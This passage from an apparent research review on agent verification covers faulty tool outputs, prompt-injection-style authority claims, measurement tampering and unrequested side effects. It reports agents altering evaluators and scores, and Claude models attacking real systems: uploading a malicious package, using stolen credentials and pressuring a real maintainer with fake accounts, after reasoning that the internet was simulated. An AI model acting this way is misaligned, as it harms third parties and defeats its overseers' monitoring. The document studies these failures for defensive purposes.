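Let N be the count that the service returns for a query with k conditions. For each condition i, the harness requests two more counts. T is the count when it leaves condition i out, and M is the count when it replaces condition i with its opposite. On a service that applies its filters correctly:

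N + M = T

Suppose a catalogue holds 400 tissue samples, including 150 tumour samples. In total, 210 samples passed quality control, 90 of them tumour samples. An agent asks how many tumour samples passed. The table gives the replies of a correct service and two faulty ones.

| Query | Correct service | Ignores the quality condition | Ignores the tumour condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, passed (N) | 90 | 150 | 210 |
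| Tumour, not passed (M) | 60 | 150 | 190 |
| Tumour (T) | 150 | 150 | 400 |
| Test of the quality condition | 90 + 60 = 150 | 150 + 150 ≠ 150 | 210 + 190 = 400 |
| Not tumour, passed (M) | 120 | 250 | 210 |
| Passed (T) | 210 | 400 | 210 |
| Test of the tumour condition | 90 + 120 = 210 | 150 + 250 = 400 | 210 + 210 ≠ 210 |

Each faulty service passes one of the two tests, so SilentGuard tests every condition. This takes two extra queries per condition, or four in this example. The method is still self-monitoring because the suspected service supplies all the numbers.

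For a list, the harness can also check exactly whether every record meets the filter, whether any record appears twice, and whether the length matches the reported total. If a service publishes its parameters, the harness rejects any request that uses an unpublished name. It can also change a filter's value and see whether the count changes. In the researchers' survey of public services, this test exposed 26 of the 28 filter names that services ignored.

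Where no exact check exists, SilentGuard uses learned rules like those of Panthi and Abdelfattah. These can be wrong, so the harness estimates how often each one would raise a false alarm. For a rule that has held on n sound examples, the estimate is 1/(n + 2). For an exact check it is zero. The harness then acts as follows:

1. If the reply passes every check, the harness releases it to the agent.
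2. If the reply fails, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new reply if that one passes.
3. If the second reply also fails, and a failed check has an estimated false alarm rate of at most 1%, the harness withholds the value.
4. If every failed check has a higher estimate, the harness releases the reply with a warning.

A learned rule therefore needs at least 98 sound examples before it can block anything. No learned rule in the experiments had more than 52, so learned rules led only to warnings, while exact checks led to withholding.

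When the harness withholds a count, it returns an instruction not to guess, but to try another query or answer that the count cannot be determined. It accepts a number in the agent's final answer only if the number came from a query that passed the check and had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Otherwise an agent could get a valid count for a looser question and present it as the answer. The harness rejects an unverified number twice and then gives the answer "cannot be determined" itself.

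### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested this on a catalogue of 400 synthetic records, with questions that combined two or three conditions. They built six faults into the service, including ignoring a filter, reporting at most five matches and treating "and" as "or". Each fault persisted for the whole run, so asking again gave the same wrong number. The table gives averages for seven open-weight models, with the lowest and highest single-model figures in brackets.

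| Protection | Wrong answers when the service is faulty | Correct answers when it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% (32–87%) | 84.9% |
| Warning from the count check | 70.1% (19–87%) | 86.3% |
| Warning, with permission to abstain | 18.2% (0–59%) | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% (0–3.7%) | 84.9% |

The researchers separated three ingredients: evidence that the count is wrong, permission to give no number, and enforcement by the harness.

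One experiment isolated the effect of evidence by having a second model judge each result. When the judge read only the request and the reply, 71.7% of answers were wrong if its verdict was given as advice and 70.8% if the harness blocked the results it rejected. Blocking had little effect because the judge could not identify which results to reject. When the judge also read the results of the extra queries, blocking reduced wrong answers to 6.1%, while giving the same verdict as advice left 71.2% wrong.

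In 77.4% of the runs in which the better-informed judge flagged a count, the agent reported that count anyway. The agents' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so the agents did not simply overlook it. They seem to have thought they had to give a number, even one they had reason to doubt.

Allowing models to abstain helped some of them. When the prompt included the warning and allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. With the same prompt but without the check's evidence, 73.3% of answers were wrong. One model still gave wrong answers in 59% of runs, even with both the warning and the option to abstain.

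SilentGuard's message to the agent also permits abstention, so the effect of enforcement should be measured by comparing 1.7% with 18.2%, not with 70.1%. The larger practical gain is that no model exceeded 4% with SilentGuard, so an operator does not need to know how a particular model reacts to warnings.

Error rates also depend on how the harness enforces verification. In one variant, it accepted only verified counts but left the rejected number visible. This led to 8.8% wrong answers on average and 24.8% for the worst model. Agents often sent new queries until one passed the check, then reported its count even though that query answered a different question.

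Stronger models had the same problem. Three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in 70.2% of faulty runs without protection and 0.5% with SilentGuard. Warning the models and letting them abstain worked well for one (2.3% wrong) but poorly for the other two (35.9% and 45.1%). When the researchers told the models to run the count check themselves, only 4.5% of answers were wrong. But on sound services, their share of correct answers fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer.

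Warnings can work when the agent has a better option than reporting the suspect value. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their warnings on ToolMaze, where agents can often complete a task with a different tool. Warnings raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Each warning listed alternative tools, and the gain disappeared without that list. In the counting tasks, no other tool could provide the answer. The case for enforcement is strongest when the check is exact and the agent cannot replace the value. When Dip and colleagues withheld results on ToolMaze based on learned checks, agents completed 32.1% of tasks, compared with 33.5% with warnings.

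### What withholding costs and what it misses

SilentGuard mostly avoids wrong answers by giving no answer. On the faulty catalogue, 95.8% of its answers were "cannot be determined". The share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4% because some faults leave some counts unchanged, and the harness withheld many of those correct counts too. For every 100 faulty runs, it gave up 14 correct answers and avoided about 72 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. If a quarter of all runs have a fault, an agent with SilentGuard answers 67% of the questions and gets 3.3% of those answers wrong, while an agent without protection answers 90% and gets 24.6% of those wrong.

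The researchers also tried automatic repair, in which the harness computes the count another way. Repair gave the correct count in 57.3% of runs with the six original faults, far more often than SilentGuard did. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness without a model on 216 tasks. Repair produced 102 wrong counts and marked 49 of them as verified, which would have given a user more reason to trust them than an ordinary reply.

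SilentGuard did less well on the new faults too. It reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, but it also reduced correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 of its wrong answers came from faults that satisfied the count identity. For example, suppose a service treats "equals" as "starts with". A query for batch_1 then also counts batch_10. If the two batches have 30 and 25 samples, the service returns 55 for batch_1 and 345 for everything else. These add up to the 400 samples in the catalogue, just as the correct figures of 30 and 370 do.

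The identity can also fail when the count is correct. If some samples have no quality-control entry, a service may include them under neither "passed" nor "not passed", and the sum comes out too low. On a live database, the total may change between two queries. The identity held on all 25 live queries tested, but that is a small sample.

The researchers gave agents documentation for nine real public services with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. A simpler check against the published parameter list had nearly the same effect on its own, with 21.0% wrong. It rejected the bad request with an error, so the agent could correct the name. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit when they moved a parameter's permitted values from the prose into the schema. Before the change, all 88 calls in their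 test used a value that the service did not recognise. Afterwards, none of 89 calls failed silently.

The parameter list does not help with services such as NCBI's gene database, where the filters are part of a free-form search text. There, 57% of answers were still wrong. The researchers later examined 60 wrong answers from services of this kind and found that the count identity would have caught 8. In 14 others, the agent had dropped one of the conditions, which left a single search term. In the remaining 38, the agent had written a different but self-consistent query, for example with plain words in place of a field name.

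In those 38 cases the service may have answered the agent's query correctly, so testing the service would not reveal the error. Li and colleagues saw the same problem with a car-sales service whose documentation listed only "used" and "new" as conditions. They asked agents for certified pre-owned cars, which the service also supports. All 23 calls requested used cars, and the service returned a plausible list each time. The count identity would hold for each list. To catch the error, a check would have to compare the query with the user's original request, which is in the agent's record.

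Sending every call twice works better than SilentGuard on faults that clear quickly. On ToolMaze tasks where only the first call to a tool failed, 60.4% of runs succeeded with this method, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. But it also repeats an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run. If the fault persists, both calls return the same wrong value.

Choosing different queries doesn't help when a service's wrong answers are consistent with each other. Dip and colleagues built a service that inflated its counts and adjusted its other replies to match. The full set of checks caught at most 2.8% of its wrong answers, and choosing the conditions at random did no better. The outdated stock records at the workshop's supplier cause the same problem without any intent to deceive.

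## False claims, altered measurements and misdescribed surroundings

The supplier's outdated records mislead the workshop's agent by accident. An outsider can also mislead it deliberately with a false claim, and an operator can describe its surroundings wrongly. Sometimes the agent misleads its manager by altering the figures the manager uses to judge it. The remedy depends on whether the truth was missing from the evidence or was available but had no effect. Replaying a run with the missing fact added can show which. If the agent then acts properly, the missing information explains the failure; otherwise, there is another cause.

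### Claims of authority

Suppose the purchasing agent receives an email, apparently from the supplier, that announces a price cut on brake pads and says the workshop's manager has agreed to buy 200. The agent can check the price with the stock service, but it has no tool for contacting the manager to confirm the agreement. If its instructions limit orders to parts that mechanics have requested, however, it can detect without that confirmation that this order falls outside them. It can then leave the order to the manager, which does little harm if the claim was true.

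Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, whose theorem describes the trade-off that unverifiable claims force on an agent, also tested how detectors and agents handle such claims. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. For example, a contracts department sends a draft agreement. In one version, the department claims that company rules have already authorised the user's email assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, it says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's prompt injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored all 8,400 emails. Their AUROCs for telling the two versions apart were 0.43 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

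The difference was observable, since anyone who compares the two emails can find the clause. The detectors check for other signs, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and the researchers kept those out of the emails. A detector trained on claims of authority would probably be much better at finding them, but it would still flag honest claims along with false ones. The detectors also never received the user's instructions, which determine whether the assistant may reply.

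An agent does receive those instructions. In a second experiment, the user either asked only for a summary of the emails or asked the agent to reply and confirm receipt. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent replied, which should be near 0% when the user wanted only a summary and near 100% when the user wanted a reply.

| User's request | Email | LLaMA-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
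| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

LLaMA sent a reply in half the cases where the user had asked for a summary and nobody had claimed authority. The claim of authority raised that rate by only about four percentage points. The deciding fact was in the model's instructions, so better verification of emails would have removed only a small part of the problem.

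SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, did worse. The researchers suggest that this training may have suppressed reactions to the wording of familiar attacks without teaching the model to respect the limits a user sets. It may also have made attacks less visible to operators who rely on the model's warnings. On 4,300 emails with injections written by people, neither model sent anything. But when the researchers asked for a warning about suspicious content, LLaMA flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

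Other failures did come from a lack of information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios without an attacker, in which a user allows the agent to handle one kind of request from a colleague and the colleague then asks for something else. In some runs, the agent had first handled between one and ten ordinary requests. This history reduced the share of out-of-scope requests that the agent carried out:

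- from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6
- from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro
- from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4

The agents still carried out at least 93% of the legitimate requests, so they had not simply become more reluctant to act. The earlier requests show what the user's permission normally covers, which the user had left vague, but they don't prove anything about the new request. Given the same history, one model made about three-quarters fewer errors, while the other two made only a quarter to a third fewer. An attacker who takes part in the early exchanges can also make an improper request look routine.

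Stating the limit outright worked better. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a permitted internal task with a request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the missing instruction explains all of their failures. GPT-5.2 still wrote to the outsider in 12% of cases.

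### Tampering with the measurement

Suppose the manager judges the purchasing agent by the share of requests it fills within two days. A script calculates this from a status column in the workshop's database. Last week the mechanics made 20 requests and 16 parts arrived on time, so the share was 80%. But the agent can write to the database. If it changes the status of the other four requests to "delivered", the script returns 100%, although no more parts have arrived. The manager might add a second measurement, the number of complaints in the purchasing inbox. If the agent could also archive emails, it could reduce that number to zero, and both measurements would then wrongly suggest that the mechanics got all their parts on time.

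*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses "measurement tampering" to mean an AI system manipulating several measurements to make an outcome falsely appear good. The agent's own actions cause the false measurements, unlike an accidental error in a tool's reply. If developers train an agent to raise a score, training favours anything that raises it, and altering the score may be easier than doing the task.

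The manager cannot detect the change from the two figures, but the harness's log contains four status updates without matching deliveries. A monitor can therefore observe the tampering only if it reads the log as well as the score. Reading the log is easy with four updates but hard when an agent takes thousands of steps that people do not fully understand.

One example in the 2023 paper is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes its tests, which check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and that 2 + 2 gives 4. A correct function would produce the same test results, but anyone who reads the code can find the fault. Roger and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could learn to tell such functions from correct ones when nobody can supply the right answers for the difficult cases.

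They built four datasets in which each example has a text describing what happened, several measurements with yes-or-no results, and a true outcome. The trusted examples are simple enough for people to be confident that the measurements are right. The untrusted examples are harder, and some are "fake positives", where every measurement is positive but the desired outcome did not occur. A method has to give genuine successes higher scores than fake positives without learning the true outcome of any untrusted example.

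The clearest of the four datasets contains short programs about a diamond in a vault. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, and the program then prints three readings that indicate whether the diamond is still there: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness remains, and earlier changes to the vault have falsified the other two readings. The second dataset contains stories about an AI system with a profit target, and in some of them the system plans to deceive an auditor. The third contains texts that a model has rewritten according to a list of conditions, and the fourth contains functions with tests.

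The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements from the text. They reasoned that a model that predicts the measurements well probably has to infer where the diamond is, so its activations should contain that information. They then trained simple readouts on the activations. They trained one of these on examples in which the measurements disagreed, because partly successful tampering leaves a measurement that does not fit the others.

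On the vault programs, four methods clearly beat the simple baselines. On the stories, the readout trained on disagreements did best but was far from perfect, and it also beat the baselines on the rewritten texts. On the functions, no method beat the simplest baseline. The methods may have done less well on the last two datasets because these contain no strong evidence of failed tampering. The approach seems to depend on failed attempts, so an agent whose attempts never fail would provide much less to learn from. The models were also small, with at most seven billion parameters, and the researchers wrote all the discrepancies themselves. Nothing in the datasets had adapted to evade detection.

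By 2026, researchers could study tampering by agents without having to stage it. *CheatBench* (2026) tested agents on ten categories of tasks and found that current agents often broke expectations of honest work. The results varied with the framing of the task, the agent's tool permissions, the behaviour of the grader and the choice of harness. A cheating rate therefore depends on the test's design as well as the model.

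For coding tasks, *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) traces the problem to the parts of grading that an agent can reach: the tests, the tools that run them, the files they read and the reports they produce. Agents have exploited all of these. In tests by METR, which evaluates AI systems, a model replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepted every submission.

Newer benchmarks can detect tampering without reading a model's activations, because they include a second measurement that is out of the model's reach. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tracks changes to files and compares results with a trusted reference. Its agents often tried to alter the evaluator when they could, and locking it eliminated these attempts. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses a scorer in the agent's workspace and an independent evaluator in an isolated container. The independent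 evaluator recalculates the result on data that the agent cannot obtain. A large gap between the two results is a reason to suspect the workspace score.

Locking the tests is not enough to catch the function that doubles its first number, because that function passes the unaltered tests. The independent evaluator could test it on 2 + 3 and get 4 instead of 5. This second kind of protection depends on the new data, because repeating the two original tests in the evaluator's isolated container would give the same misleading result.

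Tampering can also outlast the run in which it occurs. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) deals with agents that rewrite parts of their own harness and keep the changes for later rounds. If one of these changes inflates the score, further changes can build on it. A later version of the agent might do nothing wrong and still receive a false score. The log of that run would contain no act of tampering, so a monitor would also have to examine the history of the harness.

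### Real systems described as a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All occurred in cybersecurity tests by the same outside company. These tests require the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

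The people in charge also believed something false, and the transcripts contained evidence against it. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out the set that contained it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, so they appeared to have attacked real targets by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this explanation after further experiments. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the company should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models'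 beliefs from it.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but the model used credentials from one machine to enter its owner's live database.

Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognised the real internet by showing each tool reply from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the conversation. The copies considered 79% of the replies evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question in the rest.

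The comparison is imperfect because the separate copies did not have the instructions that ruled out internet access. An agent with those instructions has some reason to treat a realistic reply as part of a realistic simulation. But that reason should weaken as evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, and each reply is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten independent replies, the odds go from 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation to about 10 to 1 against it.

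Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction for most of the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% soon after the model decided to upload the package. It was near zero when the model published the package, more than a thousand actions later, and recovered to only about 30% near the end.

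The replays are stronger evidence because Anthropic changed the information given to the model and measured the effect on its behaviour. When the model was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate details. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its intended environment stayed at about 45%.

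An explicit statement had more effect. When Anthropic added a line to a tool's output identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. Mythos 5 could therefore act on the truth, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The position of a reminder in the conversation also affected whether the model stopped. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without it, the model never stopped. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came between them, and in 40% when three turns did. The reminder was the same each time, so missing information cannot explain the decline. Anthropic suspects that the model's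 recent actions created a kind of momentum.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was a permitted target because it was reachable from the test network and had the same name as the fictional company. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 became significantly less likely to proceed. A list of permitted targets might have prevented this incident.

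An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Part of the problem was that the machine it was supposed to attack had shut down, so the model could not finish its task. Anthropic replayed this moment with a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. The model then abandoned the task within four turns in every replay.

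### When the facts do not change the behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had a related incident in July. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, to accept it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted. It had enabled internet access on purpose, so this time there was no configuration error. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs.

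Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools. They replaced the conversation up to the attack with a summary, as harnesses do on long tasks, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In separate runs, they stopped to ask it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

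With about four factual clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line prevented the upload. Where the information appeared may explain the difference. Anthropic's line was in the latest tool output, whereas the clarifications were in a summary of earlier work, and the model then continued for many turns. If a reminder can lose half its effect within two or three turns, a fact in an old summary may have little influence on later actions. The incidents also involved different tasks, so position may not explain the whole difference.

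Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and compiled 15 types of invalid argument from its answers. In 90% of its responses, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated. Many human programmers keep such a file, so its presence is weak evidence of a simulation. Another argument was that the system clock showed 2026, which was the correct year.

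All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Lack of ability is not a good explanation either, because weaker Anthropic models made fewer such arguments. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task. They had no access to the training data and describe their evidence for this cause as indirect.

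Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

In a wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested on whether they would act as intended. Their better results may therefore reflect better judgement, better recognition of tests, or both.

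In 89% of these runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 made similar statements in the original incident but was wrong, so such statements are weak evidence about a model's surroundings. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model attributes it to a simulation.

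A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. UK AISI discovered its own incident through security monitoring, which on the morning of 28 July flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change.

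## Side effects outside the task

An agent can do what its user asked and still cause damage elsewhere. Suppose the workshop's manager checks the purchasing agent by looking in the database for an order of 40 oil filters. The order is there, so the check passes, but it would also pass if the agent had cut a colleague's order for brake pads to make room in the budget, because the check never reads the brake pad order.

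*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes this gap with two terms from software specification: a postcondition, which states what the task must bring about, such as the new order, and a frame condition, which states what must stay unchanged. The postcondition for the filters fits on one line, while the frame condition covers every other record the agent can change. The difficulty of writing frame conditions is called the frame problem, which Abrich traces to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes.

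### How side effects arise

When the agent itself requests the change, as with the brake pads, a complete log contains the call. If the monitor misses that call, the failure is unexamined, and a new rule can fix it.

An agent's change may trigger further changes by other software. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment and IT requests. The environment has 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules. One workflow lowers a user's clearance level when the user has more than three assets. Another then removes any asset that requires a higher clearance than the user now has. An agent that assigns one asset too many can therefore cause the user to lose others, even though each of the agent's calls returns a success message.

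When Gupta and colleagues also gave agents an audit log with the old and new value of every changed field, task success rose as much as sevenfold, so missing information explained many of the failures. They warn that such logs are slow and costly in many companies and often require elevated access. An operator may still be able to give that access to a separate monitor.

Some effects occur only after the run. The supplier collects the workshop's orders in the evening, so a check at noon can find a mistaken order in the database but not the delivery and invoice that follow a week later.

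Finally, a change can affect people or systems that the agent doesn't monitor. If a mechanic has to postpone a repair because three sets of brake pads are missing, the agent sees no evidence of the delay unless the mechanic writes to the purchasing inbox. To find out about it otherwise, the manager would have to ask the mechanics.

### Penalties for lost options

Early researchers tried to build the frame condition into the agent's objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. The robot may knock over a vase in its way because its reward depends only on the box. One remedy the paper discusses is to penalize the agent for its impact on its environment.

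A penalty for every change would also apply to changes that happen without the agent, which might reward the agent for preventing them. Later proposals therefore compared the agent's actions with doing nothing and measured lost options. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. In 2019, Turner and colleagues proposed penalising changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. A penalty for lost options is larger for breaking a vase than for moving a chair, because the agent can put the chair back.

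When an agent computes such a penalty from its own model of the world, the penalty has the same gaps as the model. Suppose the purchasing agent's model includes the order table but not the supplier's evening collection. In the model, the agent can change the brake pads from 17 sets back to 20 at any time, so the cut counts as reversible and the penalty is close to zero. In reality, the agent can't change the order back once the supplier has collected it. Making the penalty ten times as heavy would hardly help, because it would still be very small.

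### Tests for unrequested changes

Evaluators can test part of the frame condition directly if they control the environment. AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps, tests which database tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted existing records. Abrich looked for gaps in these tests by repeating the last write in correct solutions.

In one task, the agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers who still owe money for a dinner. If the agent repeats the last request, one coworker receives two requests for the same debt. The tests still pass, because they match requests to debts by recipient and don't count them. Abrich examined 16 task templates, each with three variants. The repetition changed the data in five templates, and the tests accepted the duplicate in two of these. An extra check on the number of new records rejected all six duplicates and accepted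 all six correct runs. But it also accepted an earlier run in which the agent had started playing music unasked, so each added check covers only the kind of change it was written to detect.

Such gaps can affect training as well as evaluation. Three published training methods compute their rewards from these tests on a set of tasks that includes the dinner task. A run with the duplicate would earn the full reward, so training would not discourage the duplicate. Of 249 older baseline runs that created a payment request, 29 sent the same request twice without being prompted to, and six of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, 20 of them only on checks unrelated to the number of requests.

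WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on ServiceNow, has a check for changes to fields outside the task. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent makes such a change. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag, so it is often gone before the check runs. When Abrich ran the check once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had been filled in.

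Checking after every field caught most of the extra changes but missed those in text or reference fields that the agent filled last. The browser registers a change to such a field only when the user leaves it, which here happens on the click that submits the form. A modified version that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 altered runs. Abrich designed the alterations after reading the tests' code, so these results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents encounter them.

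*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) lists forbidden changes for each task, partly so that an agent cannot succeed by emailing everyone in the company. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent must consult a policy, mark the less important one as rescheduled and post a summary in a particular Slack channel. Six checks verify that something did not happen. For example, three other Zoom meetings must keep their names, and the general channel must stay empty.

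These checks cover the mistakes the designers expected. In the published version of the task, the calendar also contains a team stand-up that no check covers, so an agent could delete it and still pass.

### A separate pass over the run

Evaluators usually cannot read a public website's database. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, instead grade web agents from screenshots and recorded actions. A model first writes the grading criteria from the task alone. These criteria cannot list everything that might go wrong, so a later step checks the run for unrequested actions with lasting effects.

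In one run, the user wanted to compare delivery times and shipping costs for a coolant sensor on two websites. The agent also added the sensor to a shopping cart. No criterion covered carts, but the separate pass detected this. Across three benchmarks and two agent models, the verifier recorded between 2 and 20 side effects per 1,000 runs.

The verifier passed only 1% of the runs that human graders had judged failures in one set, and 8% in another. This is good evidence that it rarely misses failures visible in the recordings. But the graders judged the same recordings, so their agreement with the verifier is no evidence about effects that never appeared on screen.

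Models can struggle to identify side effects even when they are recorded. Abrich cites AgentHorizon, a benchmark for automated judges. The judge that did best on side effects identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs with side effects.

### An audit of write requests

Most tests in Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues' *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) check only that the requested result exists. The researchers therefore also audited every request to change data in 2,911 runs by terminal agents, which write their own commands, and 2,914 runs by tool-use agents, which choose from a fixed set of tools.

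| | Terminal agents | Tool-use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one write request | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Write requests per run | 3.30 | 1.23 |
| Write requests refused by the platform | 31% | 2% |
| Duplicate records when the task asked for one | 2 of 200 runs | None |
| Unrequested writes when the task was only to find information | 9 of 465 runs | 2 of 466 runs |

The terminal agents sent many more write requests mainly because they retried failed ones, so the number of writes is a poor measure of side effects. Two duplicates are too few to estimate a rate, but a run that created one of them passed the benchmark's test, which checked only whether a matching record existed, so a success rate can include runs with side effects.

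Unrequested writes were rare, occurring in 1.9% of information-only runs by terminal agents and 0.4% of those by tool-use agents. But at the higher rate, a company that runs 10,000 such tasks a month would have about 190 runs with an unrequested write. In one task, the agent only had to read the access token for a private news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace the token. Replacing it could cut off every program that still used the old one, and the run would not show the effect on people who relied on those programs.

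Giving agents a fixed set of tools did not reliably limit what they could change. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, tool-use agents created scripts that ran on the server with the full permissions of the agents' credentials. Narrower permissions would have limited the possible damage, whichever tools the agents used.

The audit covered requests and the platform's replies but not the end state. If an assignment triggered the workflow that removes a user's other assets, the audit would show one requested change and no side effect. The low figures therefore apply only to changes that agents requested themselves. The tasks were also short and confined to one platform, and Bechard and colleagues expect side effects to matter more on harder tasks.

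### Comparing the end state before and after

Comparing end states can find unrequested changes without a list of forbidden ones. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, save the database tables before and after each run and identify which records the run added, deleted or changed. The run fails unless every difference matches a change that the task requires or affects only fields that the designers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Under this rule, deleting the team stand-up would fail the run even though nobody had thought to protect it.

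Suppose the workshop allows $1,000 for open orders. A colleague has ordered 20 sets of brake pads at $30 each, and there is an order for 30 wiper blades at $8 each, for a total of $840. The 40 oil filters cost $240, which would bring the total to $1,080. The agent cuts the brake pads to 17 sets and places the order, for a new total of $990. A rule in the database then marks a van repair as short of parts. A separate program, whose records the agent cannot alter, compares the tables:

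| Record | Before | After | Required by the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil filters | No order | 40 units | Yes |
| Brake pads | 20 sets | 17 sets | No |
| Thursday's van repair | Parts complete | Parts short | No |
| Wiper blades | 30 units | 30 units | No change |

The comparison finds both side effects. The log of the agent's calls records the cut to the brake pads but not the change to the repair, because the database made that change itself. The comparison can also help find writes missing from the log.

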